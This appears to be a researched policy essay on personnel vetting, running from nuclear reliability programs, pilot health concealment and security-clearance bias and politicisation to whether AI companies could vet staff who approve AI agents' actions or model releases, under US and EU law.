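Adding reporting rules may not help much, because service members at Bangor and Malmstrom already had reporting duties, and Teixeira's colleagues reported some of their concerns but held back details. People are more likely to report a friend if they expect a proportionate response, such as two weeks off duty and a conversation with a doctor. If a report usually ruins the friend's career, many will decide they aren't certain enough to speak.

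Peer reporting doesn't work when the whole group is involved, because everyone who could report has something to lose. The Air Force learned about the exam cheating at Malmstrom from a drug investigation, and about the drug use at F.E. Warren from a careless video. In both cases, the evidence came from outside the reliability program.

### Why the cases can mislead

Case reports can show that a failure is possible and how it happened, but they are poor evidence of how often vetting fails. Abrams chose Bangor because two certified technicians there committed murder within seven months. The base had 1,024 certified people, so its rate was about 200 killers per 100,000, but a base chosen for its killings can't give a fair estimate for the whole program. The PRP covered 76,588 people nationwide in 1989, and if nobody else in the program had killed anyone, the rate would have been 2.6 per 100,000.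 Abrams mentions similar breakdowns at other bases, so the true rate was probably higher, but nobody can calculate it from the cases that made the news.

Successes are also much harder to see than failures. Suppose a friend had reported Jelly, and a doctor had treated him and sent him back to work a year later. His file would show a suspension and a recovery, and nobody would know whether he would otherwise have shot himself, shot someone else or gotten better.

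Ivins's case is a rare example of harm that officials believe they prevented. In his last weeks he threatened to go out in a "blaze of glory", and a hospital committed him against his will. The Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* reports the panel's conclusion that only the commitment prevented a mass shooting. The panel could not know what he would have done, but it may well be right, since he had made explicit threats. Most interventions leave even less evidence of what they prevented.

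Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Drizpaul's drinking seemed ominous after he killed three people, but 6 percent of American service members reported alcohol dependence in a 1988 survey that Abrams cites. If certified personnel at Bangor had the same rate, about 61 of them were dependent, and nearly all of them would never kill anyone. The combination of heavy drinking, an illegal gun and claims to be an assassin is much rarer, but investigators connected those facts only after they knew whom to ask about.

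A commander in the nuclear program can suspend someone without predicting a murder, so the excuse that warning signs are clear only in hindsight is weaker there than in a criminal court. A guard who injures himself and talks about suicide is unfit to carry a rifle around nuclear weapons, even if he will never harm another person. Similarly, Alexis needed medical attention when he reported hearing voices, regardless of what he did later. The excuse is stronger in the cases of Snowden and Laatsch, because thousands of cleared people dislike government policy but still keep the government's secrets.

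Inquiries have biases. Investigators who know that a disaster happened look for someone who should have prevented it, and they usually find a missed signal because they can search every record and question everyone involved. Officials may also prefer blaming a few supervisors to admitting that their screening can't detect some offenders. The air force's explanation for Malmstrom emphasized a few individuals but also acknowledged a wider culture of fear and perfectionism. The Pentagon commissioned two broader reviews of the nuclear forces. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015), retired officers from outside the system led one of them.

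### No unauthorized detonation

Despite these failures, defenders of vetting can point out that, according to Rowan, nobody has ever detonated a nuclear warhead by accident or launched a nuclear weapon without authorization. A former air force chief of staff called the chance of a missile launch without the president's authorization "as close to zero as anything I can imagine". Two former defense secretaries, Robert McNamara and William Perry, gave luck more of the credit for avoiding nuclear war.

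The clean record provides less assurance than it seems to. If an unauthorized detonation has the same probability, *p*, every year, and the years are independent, the chance of avoiding one for 64 years, roughly the time since the Pentagon ordered strict screening in all the services, is (1 − *p*)⁶⁴. If *p* were 1 percent, that chance would be about 53 percent, so a clean record would be unsurprising. If *p* were 4.6 percent, the chance would still be about 5 percent. Most people would consider either annual risk far too high.

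The true risk is probably much lower, because several things would have to go wrong at once, but the record can't show how much of that is due to vetting. The United States also had no unauthorized detonation in the 17 years before 1962, although screening was less strict then and many weapons had no coded locks.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person every ten years would try to use a weapon without authority, and that locks and the two-person rule would stop all but one attempt in a thousand. The risk of an unauthorized detonation would be 1 in 10,000 per year. If vetting then kept out nine in ten of those people, the risk would fall to 1 in 100,000. That would be a very valuable improvement, but nobody could detect it by counting detonations, because the expected number over 64 years would fall from 0.0064 to 0.00064 and the record would almost certainly show zero in both cases.

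The Bangor killings are evidence that vetting is not the only thing that has kept nuclear weapons safe. Vetting failed to keep Metcalf and Drizpaul out of critical posts on missile submarines. There is no sign that either tried to launch a missile. Perhaps neither wanted to, but even if they had, neither could have launched one alone.

Many of the best-known close calls had little to do with the kind of person vetting is supposed to exclude. In 1961 a bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. Three of the four safety switches on one bomb failed, and the fourth prevented a detonation. In 1980 a technician in Arkansas dropped a tool that punctured a missile, which exploded and threw its warhead out of the silo. Screening might reduce such accidents slightly by removing people who are drunk or exhausted, but reliable people also make mistakes.

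Vetting deserves some credit for the officers who disbelieved false warnings of attack, but only if commanders had selected them for good judgment and not just for following instructions.

Analysts have tried to estimate human reliability more directly, with limited success. Rowan criticizes one assessment that put a trained navy operator's chance of error on a particular step at one in a million but gave no evidence for the number. She also notes that the National Academies advised against relying on such calculations to improve security at nuclear weapons sites, because it is so hard to assign probabilities to attacks.

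The program removed tens of thousands of people between 1975 and 1990, which is somewhat better evidence in its favor. Some of them would probably have made serious mistakes, and a few might have done worse. It is reasonable to think that removing them made the remaining force safer, though nobody can say by how much.

Almost all of this experience also comes from peacetime. Abrams notes that under its rules at the time, the PRP was "a peacetime program" whose procedures might be impractical in war. In a crisis, people the program had never screened might handle nuclear weapons, while exhaustion and fear made everyone less reliable. The clean record is little evidence of how safe the weapons would be then.

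## What audits and surveys show about concealment, bias and misuse

A program that removes people for illness gives them a reason to hide it. People who hide an illness often go without treatment, so a strict program can leave sicker people at work than a forgiving one would.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 nuclear technicians become depressed in a year. If commanders remove everyone who seeks care, perhaps 30 come forward and lose their duties, and 70 keep working untreated. If commanders let most patients stay on duty, perhaps 70 come forward. Ten of those lose their duties and 60 work while in treatment, which leaves 30 technicians working untreated. The lenient policy is safer if a treated technician poses less than two-thirds of the risk of an untreated one.

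Harsher penalties for concealment won't necessarily prevent it. A technician may think that reporting her depression has a 30 percent chance of ending her career, and that hiding it has a 5 percent chance of being discovered. The penalty for getting caught would have to be more than six times as bad for her as losing her career to make reporting the better choice. Employers have few penalties that severe, so they have to make reporting safer or discovery more likely.

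### Pilots who avoid doctors

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in pilots, who lose their livelihood if they lose their medical certificate.

In March 2015 Andreas Lubitz, the copilot of a Germanwings airliner, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The captain could not get back in because airlines had strengthened their cockpit doors after September 11, 2001, to keep hijackers out. French accident investigators reported a year later that a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash and recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Lubitz did not tell his employer, and neither did his doctors. The investigators thought Lubitz had probably feared losing his career.

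Hiding illness is common among pilots, though almost none of those who do it will do anything like this. *Mental health of airline pilots in France* reports an anonymous online survey of 1,220 airline pilots, 28.3 percent of whom did not want to tell their medical examiner about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate. 54.0 percent said they would be willing to report symptoms if a procedure guaranteed no effect on their careers. The other 46 percent did not say they would, though some of them may have had nothing to report.

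*Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* compared 3,765 American pilots with 1,405 Canadian ones. Fifty-six percent of the Americans and 55 percent of the Canadians had at some time avoided health care because they feared losing their flying status. In the American survey, 26.8 percent said they had misrepresented or withheld health information, and 7 percent had not disclosed a prescription drug, according to Practical Neurology's *Airline pilots may hide medical problems according to new research study*.

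Military pilots are closer to the nuclear case, since a bomber pilot with nuclear duties has to satisfy both the flight surgeon and the PRP. *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* covers the 264 military pilots in the American survey. Seventy-two percent had avoided care, 42.5 percent had withheld information at a medical screening, and about a third had flown with a new symptom they thought needed a doctor. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that military pilots avoided care or withheld information more often than civilian pilots, though it notes that the military sample was fairly small.

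These percentages are rough. The American researchers recruited volunteers, partly through advertisements on pilots' social media, and pilots unhappy with the medical rules may have been more willing to answer. The definition of avoidance is also broad and may include a pilot who once asked a friend about a sore knee. The figure for withheld information matters more for vetting, because the PRP's medical reviewers start from health records.

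### Service members and clearance holders

No published survey seems to have asked PRP members whether they hide illness, so the nearest evidence comes from the wider military. About 44 percent of military personnel worry that their leaders would treat them differently if they sought mental health care, according to *Alcohol Use and Operational Readiness in the U.S. Active-duty Military*. The same review reports that people who sought treatment were discharged more often than those who didn't. Sicker people are more likely both to seek help and to leave, so this doesn't prove that seeking treatment harmed their careers. But soldiers who see colleagues seek treatment and then leave the service may still conclude that it did.

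People also answer differently when they are warned about the consequences of their answers. *Outpatient Mental Health Treatment Utilization and Military Career Impact* cites research in which service members disclosed suicidal thoughts less often when told that their responses could lead to a referral. PRP members know from the start that what they tell a doctor may reach their commander, so their medical files probably understate how many of them are ill.

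Officials have tried to make it safer for service members to seek care. In 2009 the army began testing confidential alcohol treatment, and soldiers used it, but the army did not expand the pilot. The Brandon Act requires a confidential referral for service members who ask for a mental health evaluation, and a 2023 policy lets some of them get treatment without their commanders hearing of it. Confidentiality rules help nuclear technicians less, because medical staff must report anything that could affect a technician's reliability.

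The government has a stronger reply for clearances. Between 2012 and 2023, its adjudicators took 7,707,459 actions, and 142,336 of them involved concerns about psychological conditions under Guideline I. According to DCSA's *Behavioral mental health treatment not an automatic disqualifier for security clearance* (2025), 1,165 people were refused or lost a clearance over psychological concerns combined with another problem. Only 178 received adverse letters on psychological grounds alone, or about one for every 800 actions that raised such concerns. None of them lost eligibility merely for seeking treatment. In an earlier fact sheet, DCSA (2024) explains that the usual problem was that people ignored medical advice or didn't get help they clearly needed.

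These numbers should reassure clearance holders who are putting off a visit to a psychologist, but they don't show that the fear is baseless. They cover only final decisions, so they leave out a contractor who loses her job while her case drags on. They also leave out people who hid an illness successfully or never applied. If the sickest people avoid doctors, adjudicators will rarely have a psychological reason to refuse anyone. The figures also cover only clearances, whereas a PRP commander can suspend someone from nuclear duty without any finding against her.

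### What auditors found in the nuclear programs

Auditors have found that pressure from inspectors and shortages of staff both affect how commanders apply the rules.

In its 1992 review, GAO found that the Defense Department was revising the PRP's main directive to deal with untrained monitors, vague screening criteria, weak peer reporting and the lack of periodic reinvestigations. Two Pentagon reviews in 2014, which GAO summarized in 2017, found something closer to the opposite problem, with units running their reliability programs largely to get through inspections. Inspectors read hundreds of personnel and medical files at a time and cited units for filling out forms in the wrong color of ink. One person's mistake could make a whole submarine or air wing fail the inspection and possibly lose some of its nuclear role.

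This gave commanders a reason to suspend people needlessly, and some did so after every outside medical appointment. It also made honesty riskier, because an airman who mentioned a minor treatment created a record that an inspector could fault. The Defense Department has since told inspectors to rely more on interviews and hypothetical scenarios. Officials at one Air Force wing told GAO that their people now felt more comfortable disclosing problems and mistakes. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from managers at a single wing rather than from the people who would have to disclose.

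The clearest example of staffing pressure is the air force's decision to move its guards, who were in short supply, out of the PRP. The army and navy, which had no such shortage, left theirs in. The air force had a reasonable argument that the PRP duplicated its separate program for armed personnel, and its new standard kept what the Pentagon considered the essential elements of reliability. But at the time of the audit, the air force had not yet reviewed how well the change worked.

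GAO also criticized how the Pentagon tracked its reforms. The Pentagon had recorded key risks for only 63 of 247 recommendations and parts of recommendations. A reform that saves commanders paperwork may also let an unfit person through, and officials who don't record that risk are unlikely to check for it later.

In the Energy Department's sister program, the inspector general found that agents who transport nuclear weapons could temporarily lose their duties with no deadline for a decision (Tabirian, *DOE IG Identifies Delays in Human Reliability Program Adjudication Process*). An agent deciding whether to admit to a drinking problem therefore could not find out how long he might be off duty.

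No public audit seems to have measured how often a lack of replacements leads commanders to keep people whose reliability they doubt. This would be hard to measure from files, since a commander who knowingly ignores a problem doesn't record it.

### Race and gender in clearance decisions

A system that relies on common-sense judgment leaves room for prejudice. RAND's *Assessing the Potential for Racial Bias in the Security Clearance Process* lists several ways it could enter. An adjudicator may be more lenient with people who resemble him, or may treat an applicant as typical of a group. Debt and arrest records may also reflect inequalities from outside the system, and software trained on past decisions could repeat those inequalities.

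In *An Examination of Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities*, Lo, Ciani and colleagues (2023) looked for such differences in the records of 976,858 sailors, Marines, civilians and contractors in the Navy Department from 2017 to 2019. They believed theirs was the first study of its kind on any federal vetting program. They matched personnel files, which record race, to security files, which don't, and compared how often each group had trouble with vetting. Each percentage below is a share of the people who could have had that outcome.

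| Group | Notice of intent to deny or revoke | Denied or revoked | Access suspended locally | Any negative outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
| American Indian or Alaskan Native | 1.6% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 3.1% |
| Multiracial | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Hispanic | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| White | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
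| Women | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| Men | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.9% |

The researchers found no conclusive evidence of disparities, with one exception. The odds of a negative outcome were 21.5 percent higher for American Indian and Alaskan Native women than for white women. The evidence for this difference is weak because it passed only a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in one direction and is easier to pass, and its plausible range included zero. The study also made about 60 such comparisons, and around three would pass the usual threshold by chance alone.

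Lo and colleagues suggest that standardized procedures, and adjudicators who mostly don't see an applicant's race, may keep the process fair. That could be right, but the results are so uniform that they raise a question about the data. Age, type of employment and foreign birth also predicted almost nothing. Police arrest men far more often than women, and the guidelines count arrests, yet men and women had identical rates of every outcome. The study also cites evidence that Black and Hispanic sailors and Marines were more likely than white ones to face a recorded investigation or court-martial, and one might expect some of that disparity to appear in security files.

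An error in matching the two sets of files would produce this pattern, because it would pair people with other people's outcomes and hide any real difference. There is no direct evidence of such an error, but the lack of difference is a good reason to repeat the analysis before relying on it.

A later PERSEREC study did find differences by race and gender. It used fiscal year 2022 data from across the Defense Department, including 437,162 people whose eligibility was under adjudication. Race and gender were related to how long cases took, who received a notice of intent to deny or revoke, and who got a less than favorable decision. These relationships were statistically significant but weak, and in a group that large even a trivial difference can be significant. On present evidence, there are probably small disparities in final decisions but not large ones. Neither study provides much evidence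 about people who never applied because they expected unfair treatment.

### Loyalty boards and the Oppenheimer hearing

Officials can also misuse vetting deliberately. The loyalty program that President Truman began in 1947 let boards dismiss federal employees over their associations, often on the word of informants whom the accused could not question. The historian Landon Storrs estimates that the program and its successor led to about 2,700 dismissals and 12,000 resignations by 1956. Many of those who resigned did so without any board having to prove anything.

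President Eisenhower's 1953 order added "sexual perversion" to the grounds for removal, and agencies used it to drive out gay men and lesbians. Officials argued that foreign agents could blackmail them. But the rule itself made them easier to blackmail, because exposure would cost them their jobs. Since 1995, Executive Order 12968 has barred agencies from denying a clearance solely because of sexual orientation.

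The most famous case involved J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the wartime laboratory that built the atomic bomb. He later advised against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb, which made him powerful enemies. The Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. After a hearing the next spring, a three-member board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commission agreed, four to one. The FBI had listened in on his conversations with his lawyers, and its reports reached the commission's chairman, who wanted Oppenheimer out. His consulting contract had about a day left, so the decision protected very few secrets.

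The commission could cite a lie Oppenheimer had told security officers during the war about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. An adjudicator today would take such a lie seriously, but officials had known about it for years and had kept clearing him while they wanted his advice. In 2022, 55 years after his death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the 1954 decision because the process had been unfair.

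### Clearances by presidential order

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered interim Top Secret clearances, lasting up to six months, for people on a list from the White House counsel. He said a backlog had kept new staff from starting work. Interim access is routine, but security officials normally decide who gets it after quick checks.

That March he ordered agencies to withdraw clearances from former President Biden, members of his family and other opponents, saying their access was "no longer in the national interest". In August 2025 his administration revoked the clearances of 37 more current and former officials, according to the Associated Press's *Former Air Force Secretary says he'll sue Trump administration* (2026). Some had worked on the assessment that Russia interfered in the 2016 election to help him. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national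 intelligence, accused the group of politicizing or leaking intelligence. In August 2026 the administration revoked the clearance of Frank Kendall, a former air force secretary, claiming he had disclosed sensitive information about the jet that Qatar gave Trump. Kendall denies disclosing anything classified and says he will sue.

Someone dismissed over a security clearance may struggle to challenge the decision in court. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the executive branch decides who may see its secrets, and that an outside body reviewing a dismissal may not review the merits of the clearance decision behind it. Lower courts disagree about how broadly that ruling applies.

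Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and now Kendall, lost his clearance under the March 2025 order and sued. A federal judge ruled for him in December 2025 and he got his clearance back, but the government appealed. According to Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit*, Zaid's lawyer told the appeals judges in May 2026 that Zaid had received no notice, investigation, interview or chance to appeal. The lawyer argued that courts can review a case like this because the president announced the result first and left the agencies to carry it out.

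That same month, in a related appeal over orders against large law firms, a government lawyer told the court that a president could revoke someone's clearance because of their race or religion, or because they refused to pay a $1 million bribe, and that no court could review the decision (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*).

Kelli-Ann Reilly, a financial analyst with 26 years at the FBI, brought a complaint from the other side of politics. She had told her supervisor that the 2020 election had involved irregularities and that courts might overturn it. Within a month the bureau suspended her clearance and put her on unpaid leave. It said she had repeated baseless conspiracy theories linked to possibly violent groups, which might leave her open to manipulation. In June 2026 a federal judge in Florida called her allegations "profoundly troubling" but held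 that he had no power to hear them, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Plaintiff Can't Litigate Claim That "Security Clearance Process" Was Used* (2026). Zaid had overcome that obstacle. The judge had to assume that Reilly's account was true, and no court has tested it.

Zaid won, at least for now, after the president skipped the usual process, while Reilly lost because the FBI had used it. An official who wants to punish an opponent may therefore be safer from the courts if he opens an investigation and cites a guideline. Grounds are easy to find, because most people have a debt, a foreign friend or an unwise remark in their past, and every doubt counts against the individual.

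Whoever controls vetting controls who may hold authority, and can select for personal loyalty as easily as for reliability. Political use of vetting also discourages people from disclosing their problems. An analyst who thinks a future administration may search her file for a pretext to remove her has one more reason not to tell a security officer about her depression.

Written reasons, a hearing and an appeal to someone outside the chain of command make this kind of abuse harder. But most of these protections for clearance holders rest on executive orders, which a president can change or set aside. The president therefore has more say than anyone else over who passes vetting, even though neither the PRP nor the clearance system vets the president.

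## Whether AI companies could vet the people who approve AI actions

The government that vets missile crews can search police and intelligence files and prosecute people who lie on its forms. An AI company, as an ordinary employer, can buy some of the same checks, but employment law forbids others, and the most useful counterintelligence records belong to the government. A company also has to work out whom to vet, which is harder than in a missile squadron because so many jobs now include some power to approve AI actions.

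### Who the approvers are

The largest group approves single actions. For example, an engineer lets a coding agent change a database, or an insurance clerk lets an agent pay a claim. Most of these people work for firms that use AI systems rather than build them, and most could do only limited harm.

A much smaller group decides whether a developer releases a model. Under Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made that decision once a model became capable enough to raise serious concerns. In the same year, OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety problems. Other staff influence these decisions without formally approving them, especially the testers who report what a model can do.

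Some people can also halt a running system. An on-call engineer may fail to stop an agent that is doing damage, or may stop one that a hospital depends on.

The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how developers of the most capable general-purpose models can divide these responsibilities. A board committee oversees the risks, and executives such as the head of research or product manage them. Another executive, who must not run those parts of the business, monitors how well they do it. The nuclear program has no such separation, since the commander who certifies a technician usually needs her to fill a post. Under the code, however, the head of product still manages the risks of a release, despite being the person who may gain the most from it.

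### Grading the posts

The nuclear program grades its posts by access and technical knowledge. For AI, access could mean being in a position to approve a consequential action, or to alter a model, its safeguards or the record of approvals. Technical knowledge could mean knowing how to do any of these in a way that normal monitoring would miss. A post needs a grade only if its holder could help cause very large and irreversible harm.

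| Role | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who approves an agent's changes to power-grid controls | Critical | Can pass a harmful change and disguise it as routine |
| Operator who approves the same changes from a summary | Critical | Can cause the change without understanding it |
| Executive who signs off a model that could help attackers | Critical | Can cause the release |
| Tester whose results the executive relies on | Critical | Can reach the model and hide a dangerous result |
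| Administrator who decides which actions need approval | Critical | Can remove the human approver altogether |
| Board member who can delay a release but not order one | Controlled | Can withhold a check but can't act alone |
| Duty manager who can halt a system but not change it | Controlled | Access without technical knowledge |
| Clerk who approves small refunds | None | Little harm, and easy to reverse |

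The operator with the summary gets the higher grade because she can cause the change, just as a launch officer's post is critical because he can cause a launch. But she also has to judge whether the change is safe, and she may not have the information to do so. Grading her post as critical means someone will check her debts and drinking, but it doesn't give her that information.

It makes more sense to base vetting on what a person can approve than on their job title, since the same engineer may approve both harmless requests and changes to a live payment system. Suppose a company has 3,000 engineers who approve agents' requests, and only 60 of them can approve changes that could do grave harm. At the government's 2018 price of $5,596 for a Top Secret investigation, vetting all 3,000 would cost about $16.8 million, while vetting the 60 would cost about $336,000. People also accumulate permissions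 as they change teams. The European code calls for a review at least every six months of who can reach an unreleased model's parameters, and a company could review its list of approvers at the same time.

### What vetting exists in late 2026

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that most technology companies' background checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment. They argue that such checks can't reveal whether someone is vulnerable to blackmail or in contact with a foreign intelligence service.

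Developers' published policies concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. A thief who copied them could run the model elsewhere. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts 11 company policies that cover the security of weights. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that two people had to authorize access to its weights. This version of the two-person rule protects the model from theft but doesn't govern who may approve the model's actions.

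The European code has the same emphasis. Companies that sign it agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased model parameters or to the systems that control that access. They also agree to "periodic personnel integrity testing". The code doesn't specify what a background check must include, and a company may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective. Its definition of insider threats includes senior management, but the duty to check doesn't cover an executive who approves a release but can't access the parameters, or approvers at firms that only use the model. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, nevertheless judged that the code's safety and security chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices".

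The most detailed proposal is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It drafts rules for the fifth of five levels of security for model weights, which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined in a 2024 RAND report. A company at the fifth level could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable states. The proposal would assign every position to one of five sensitivity levels. Everyone would fill in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire, and people at the top two sensitivity levels would also be interviewed, along with their references.

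The other requirements increase with access. From the third level, staff would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. At the fourth they would also give notice of travel, and at the fifth they would accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. The company would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Clearance holders update their questionnaires every five years, although automated checks continue in between.

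This is a preliminary draft and doesn't describe what laboratories do. Security officials from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it, but that doesn't commit either company. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any private company can vet people well enough to meet the threat they describe. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which is about protecting research ideas, similarly calls for intensive vetting and limits on remote work and travel at its highest levels. It warns that some measures may need government support.

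American law adds little so far. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from insiders as well as outsiders, but it doesn't prescribe background checks. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defense, energy and intelligence officials to develop security partnerships with willing AI companies by October 3, 2026. The partnerships may include help with personnel vetting but don't have to.

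Some firms that use AI agents already vet staff for other reasons. Civil nuclear plants assess their workers' psychology and test them for drugs. Federally approved standards require electric utilities to confirm a person's identity and check seven years of their criminal history before giving them access to important control systems. An engineer who approves an agent's changes to those systems would probably need the same access and so go through the same check. A utility must repeat the check at least every seven years, so it could take years to reveal that someone had started drinking.

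### What an American employer may ask

Suppose an AI company in San Francisco wants Paul, the hypothetical engineer with $31,000 of credit card debt and a Portuguese wife, to approve its AI agents' changes to critical systems. A clearance adjudicator could ask him about almost anything, but his employer has to work within federal and California law.

*Health.* Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, the company can't ask about disabilities or require a medical examination before it offers Paul the job. After a conditional offer, it can require an examination if everyone entering the same kind of job has one. Once he starts work, any examination must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. Federal guidance allows periodic examinations for some jobs that affect public safety, such as firefighting, if the employer limits them to specific concerns. The company could argue that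 approving changes to a power grid is similar, but it couldn't count on winning.

The nuclear program's doctors tell a commander about anything that might affect reliability, but an employer must keep medical information confidential and can generally tell an employee's manager only what restrictions or accommodations the employee needs. A company can't avoid these rules by calling a psychiatric questionnaire a personality test. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that a test partly designed to diagnose mental illness was a medical examination, even though the employer had used it to choose managers.

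The Americans with Disabilities Act counts alcohol tests as medical examinations, but not tests for illegal drugs. California's constitutional right to privacy limits random testing by private employers. In 1990 a state appeals court upheld a verdict for a railroad computer programmer who was fired for refusing a random urine test, and rejected the railroad's claim that safety justified testing her. Paul's job would affect safety more directly than hers did, so a court might decide his case differently.

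The company generally can't ask Paul about the cannabis he smoked until 14 months ago, because California has protected most off-duty use since 2024. The state exempts jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test. It makes exceptions for some security firms and drug companies, and for investigations of a specific loss when the employer reasonably suspects the person. The government can still test some contractors' staff in national security work. A company probably loses little by being unable to screen people with polygraphs, because the tests would flag so many loyal people.

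The company needs Paul's written permission to obtain his credit report, and must show it to him before rejecting him because of it. California restricts credit checks to certain jobs, but these include management jobs and jobs with access to trade secrets, which would cover many approvers at an AI developer.

California employers must normally wait until they have made a conditional offer before asking about convictions, and then consider how an old offense relates to the job. With few exceptions, they can't consider an arrest that didn't lead to a conviction, although a commander in the nuclear personnel reliability program can consider one.

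*Family, politics and attitude.* Refusing Paul the post because of his in-laws in Lisbon could lead to a claim of discrimination over national origin or marital status. California also bars employers from controlling their workers' political activities. Copying the nuclear program's demand for a positive attitude would be especially risky. California's frontier AI law protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report serious dangers, a protection Major Hering lacked when he asked about a president's sanity. A company that removed an approver for asking awkward questions could therefore face a retaliation claim.

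A private employer can still verify Paul's identity and work history, talk to his references, record every approval he grants, and require a second person to approve the most dangerous actions. It can limit his hours and take him off approvals for a week when his manager thinks he is exhausted. These measures resemble the nuclear program's daily observation much more than its medical and loyalty checks, and they are the easiest to justify to Paul.

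### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives approvers there stronger protection. An employer needs a specific legal basis to use health data, and can process criminal records only under official control or where EU or national law authorizes it. Consent usually isn't enough, because regulators doubt that someone who needs a job can freely refuse.

This makes the European code's call for background checks awkward to carry out. A voluntary code probably doesn't give an employer the legal authority to collect criminal records, so a company has to rely on national rules, which differ. In Germany, it may also need its works council to agree before it installs software that monitors staff. A multinational company could therefore vet two people with the same permissions very differently. If it wants one standard, it has to use only checks that are legal everywhere, or give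 the most dangerous permissions only to staff in countries that allow deeper checks.

### Foreign staff

Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the people who build AI systems, because the government normally grants clearances only to citizens. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that, as of July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of these researchers are citizens, but excluding noncitizens would still remove a large share of the available expertise.

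Companies generally can't impose a citizens-only rule on their own. US law forbids them to prefer citizens over refugees and most permanent residents unless a law, regulation or government contract requires them to. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle federal claims that its export-control checks had discriminated against workers who weren't citizens.

Export controls, by contrast, can require a company to consider a worker's nationality. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Chinese engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to China, and the company may need a license. An AI model makes this rule harder to follow because it can generate controlled information on demand. A tester who asks an unreleased model about weapons could receive information he isn't allowed to see, perhaps without anyone knowing until it appears on his screen.

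In June 2026 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person could use two of its models. Just Security reports that the company couldn't screen users by nationality, so it suspended the models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees' access. The department lifted the order on June 30, after 18 days.

Just Security recommends graduated vetting instead of a ban. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and government watch lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would undergo a review of their contacts with certain countries, including regular travel and business ties. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would have to satisfy something like the clearance guidelines. Existing rules for weapons technology already use such a review of contacts for some transfers. But those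 rules also set a policy of refusing licenses for Chinese citizens, so a company might have to keep them out of weapons-related tests even if they passed vetting.

Nationality is a crude measure of the danger. A permanent resident from China doesn't count as a foreign person under export law, and an American citizen can sell secrets. Checking someone's contacts and conduct at least provides evidence about that individual.

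### Applicants who aren't who they claim to be

A background check is useless if it examines the wrong person. Gekker and colleagues describe North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated images to get American technology jobs. Some had accomplices who kept company laptops at an American address so the operatives could use them from abroad.

In July 2024 the security training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired one of these impostors as a software engineer. He passed four video interviews, and he passed a background check because it covered the American whose identity he had stolen. Nobody caught him until his new laptop began to load malware. KnowBe4 said he had not gained access to its systems.

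A longer investigation of the same stolen identity might have made the applicant look even more trustworthy. It would be better for someone to meet the applicant in person, compare him with his documents and his references' descriptions, and later check that the same person is doing the job. Fingerprints would help too, but a private company generally can't have the FBI check them unless a specific law allows it. A vetted employee who works remotely can also hand his login to someone else. A company can reduce this risk by requiring employees to make the most dangerous approvals in an office, though this is somewhat less convenient and makes recruitment harder.

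### The precedent of biological laboratories

The vetting of scientists who work with dangerous pathogens is the closest precedent, since many of these scientists work for universities and private companies. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress barred fugitives, unlawful drug users, people with serious criminal convictions and certain others from possessing the most dangerous pathogens. A 2002 law required laboratories to register, and the FBI began checking everyone who needed access.

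The FBI's conclusion in 2008 that Bruce Ivins had sent the letters raised the question of whether these checks were enough. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government, considered a national reliability program like the nuclear one but recommended against it in 2009. It found too little evidence that such a program would identify dangerous insiders to justify the burden on research, and it worried about driving scientists away. It preferred to strengthen existing practices and encourage a culture in which people took responsibility for what they noticed.

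A National Research Council committee reached a similar conclusion that year. It wanted the government to rank pathogens by risk and apply the strictest rules only to the most dangerous. It also wanted people who failed the FBI's check to be able to explain their circumstances, not just correct factual errors.

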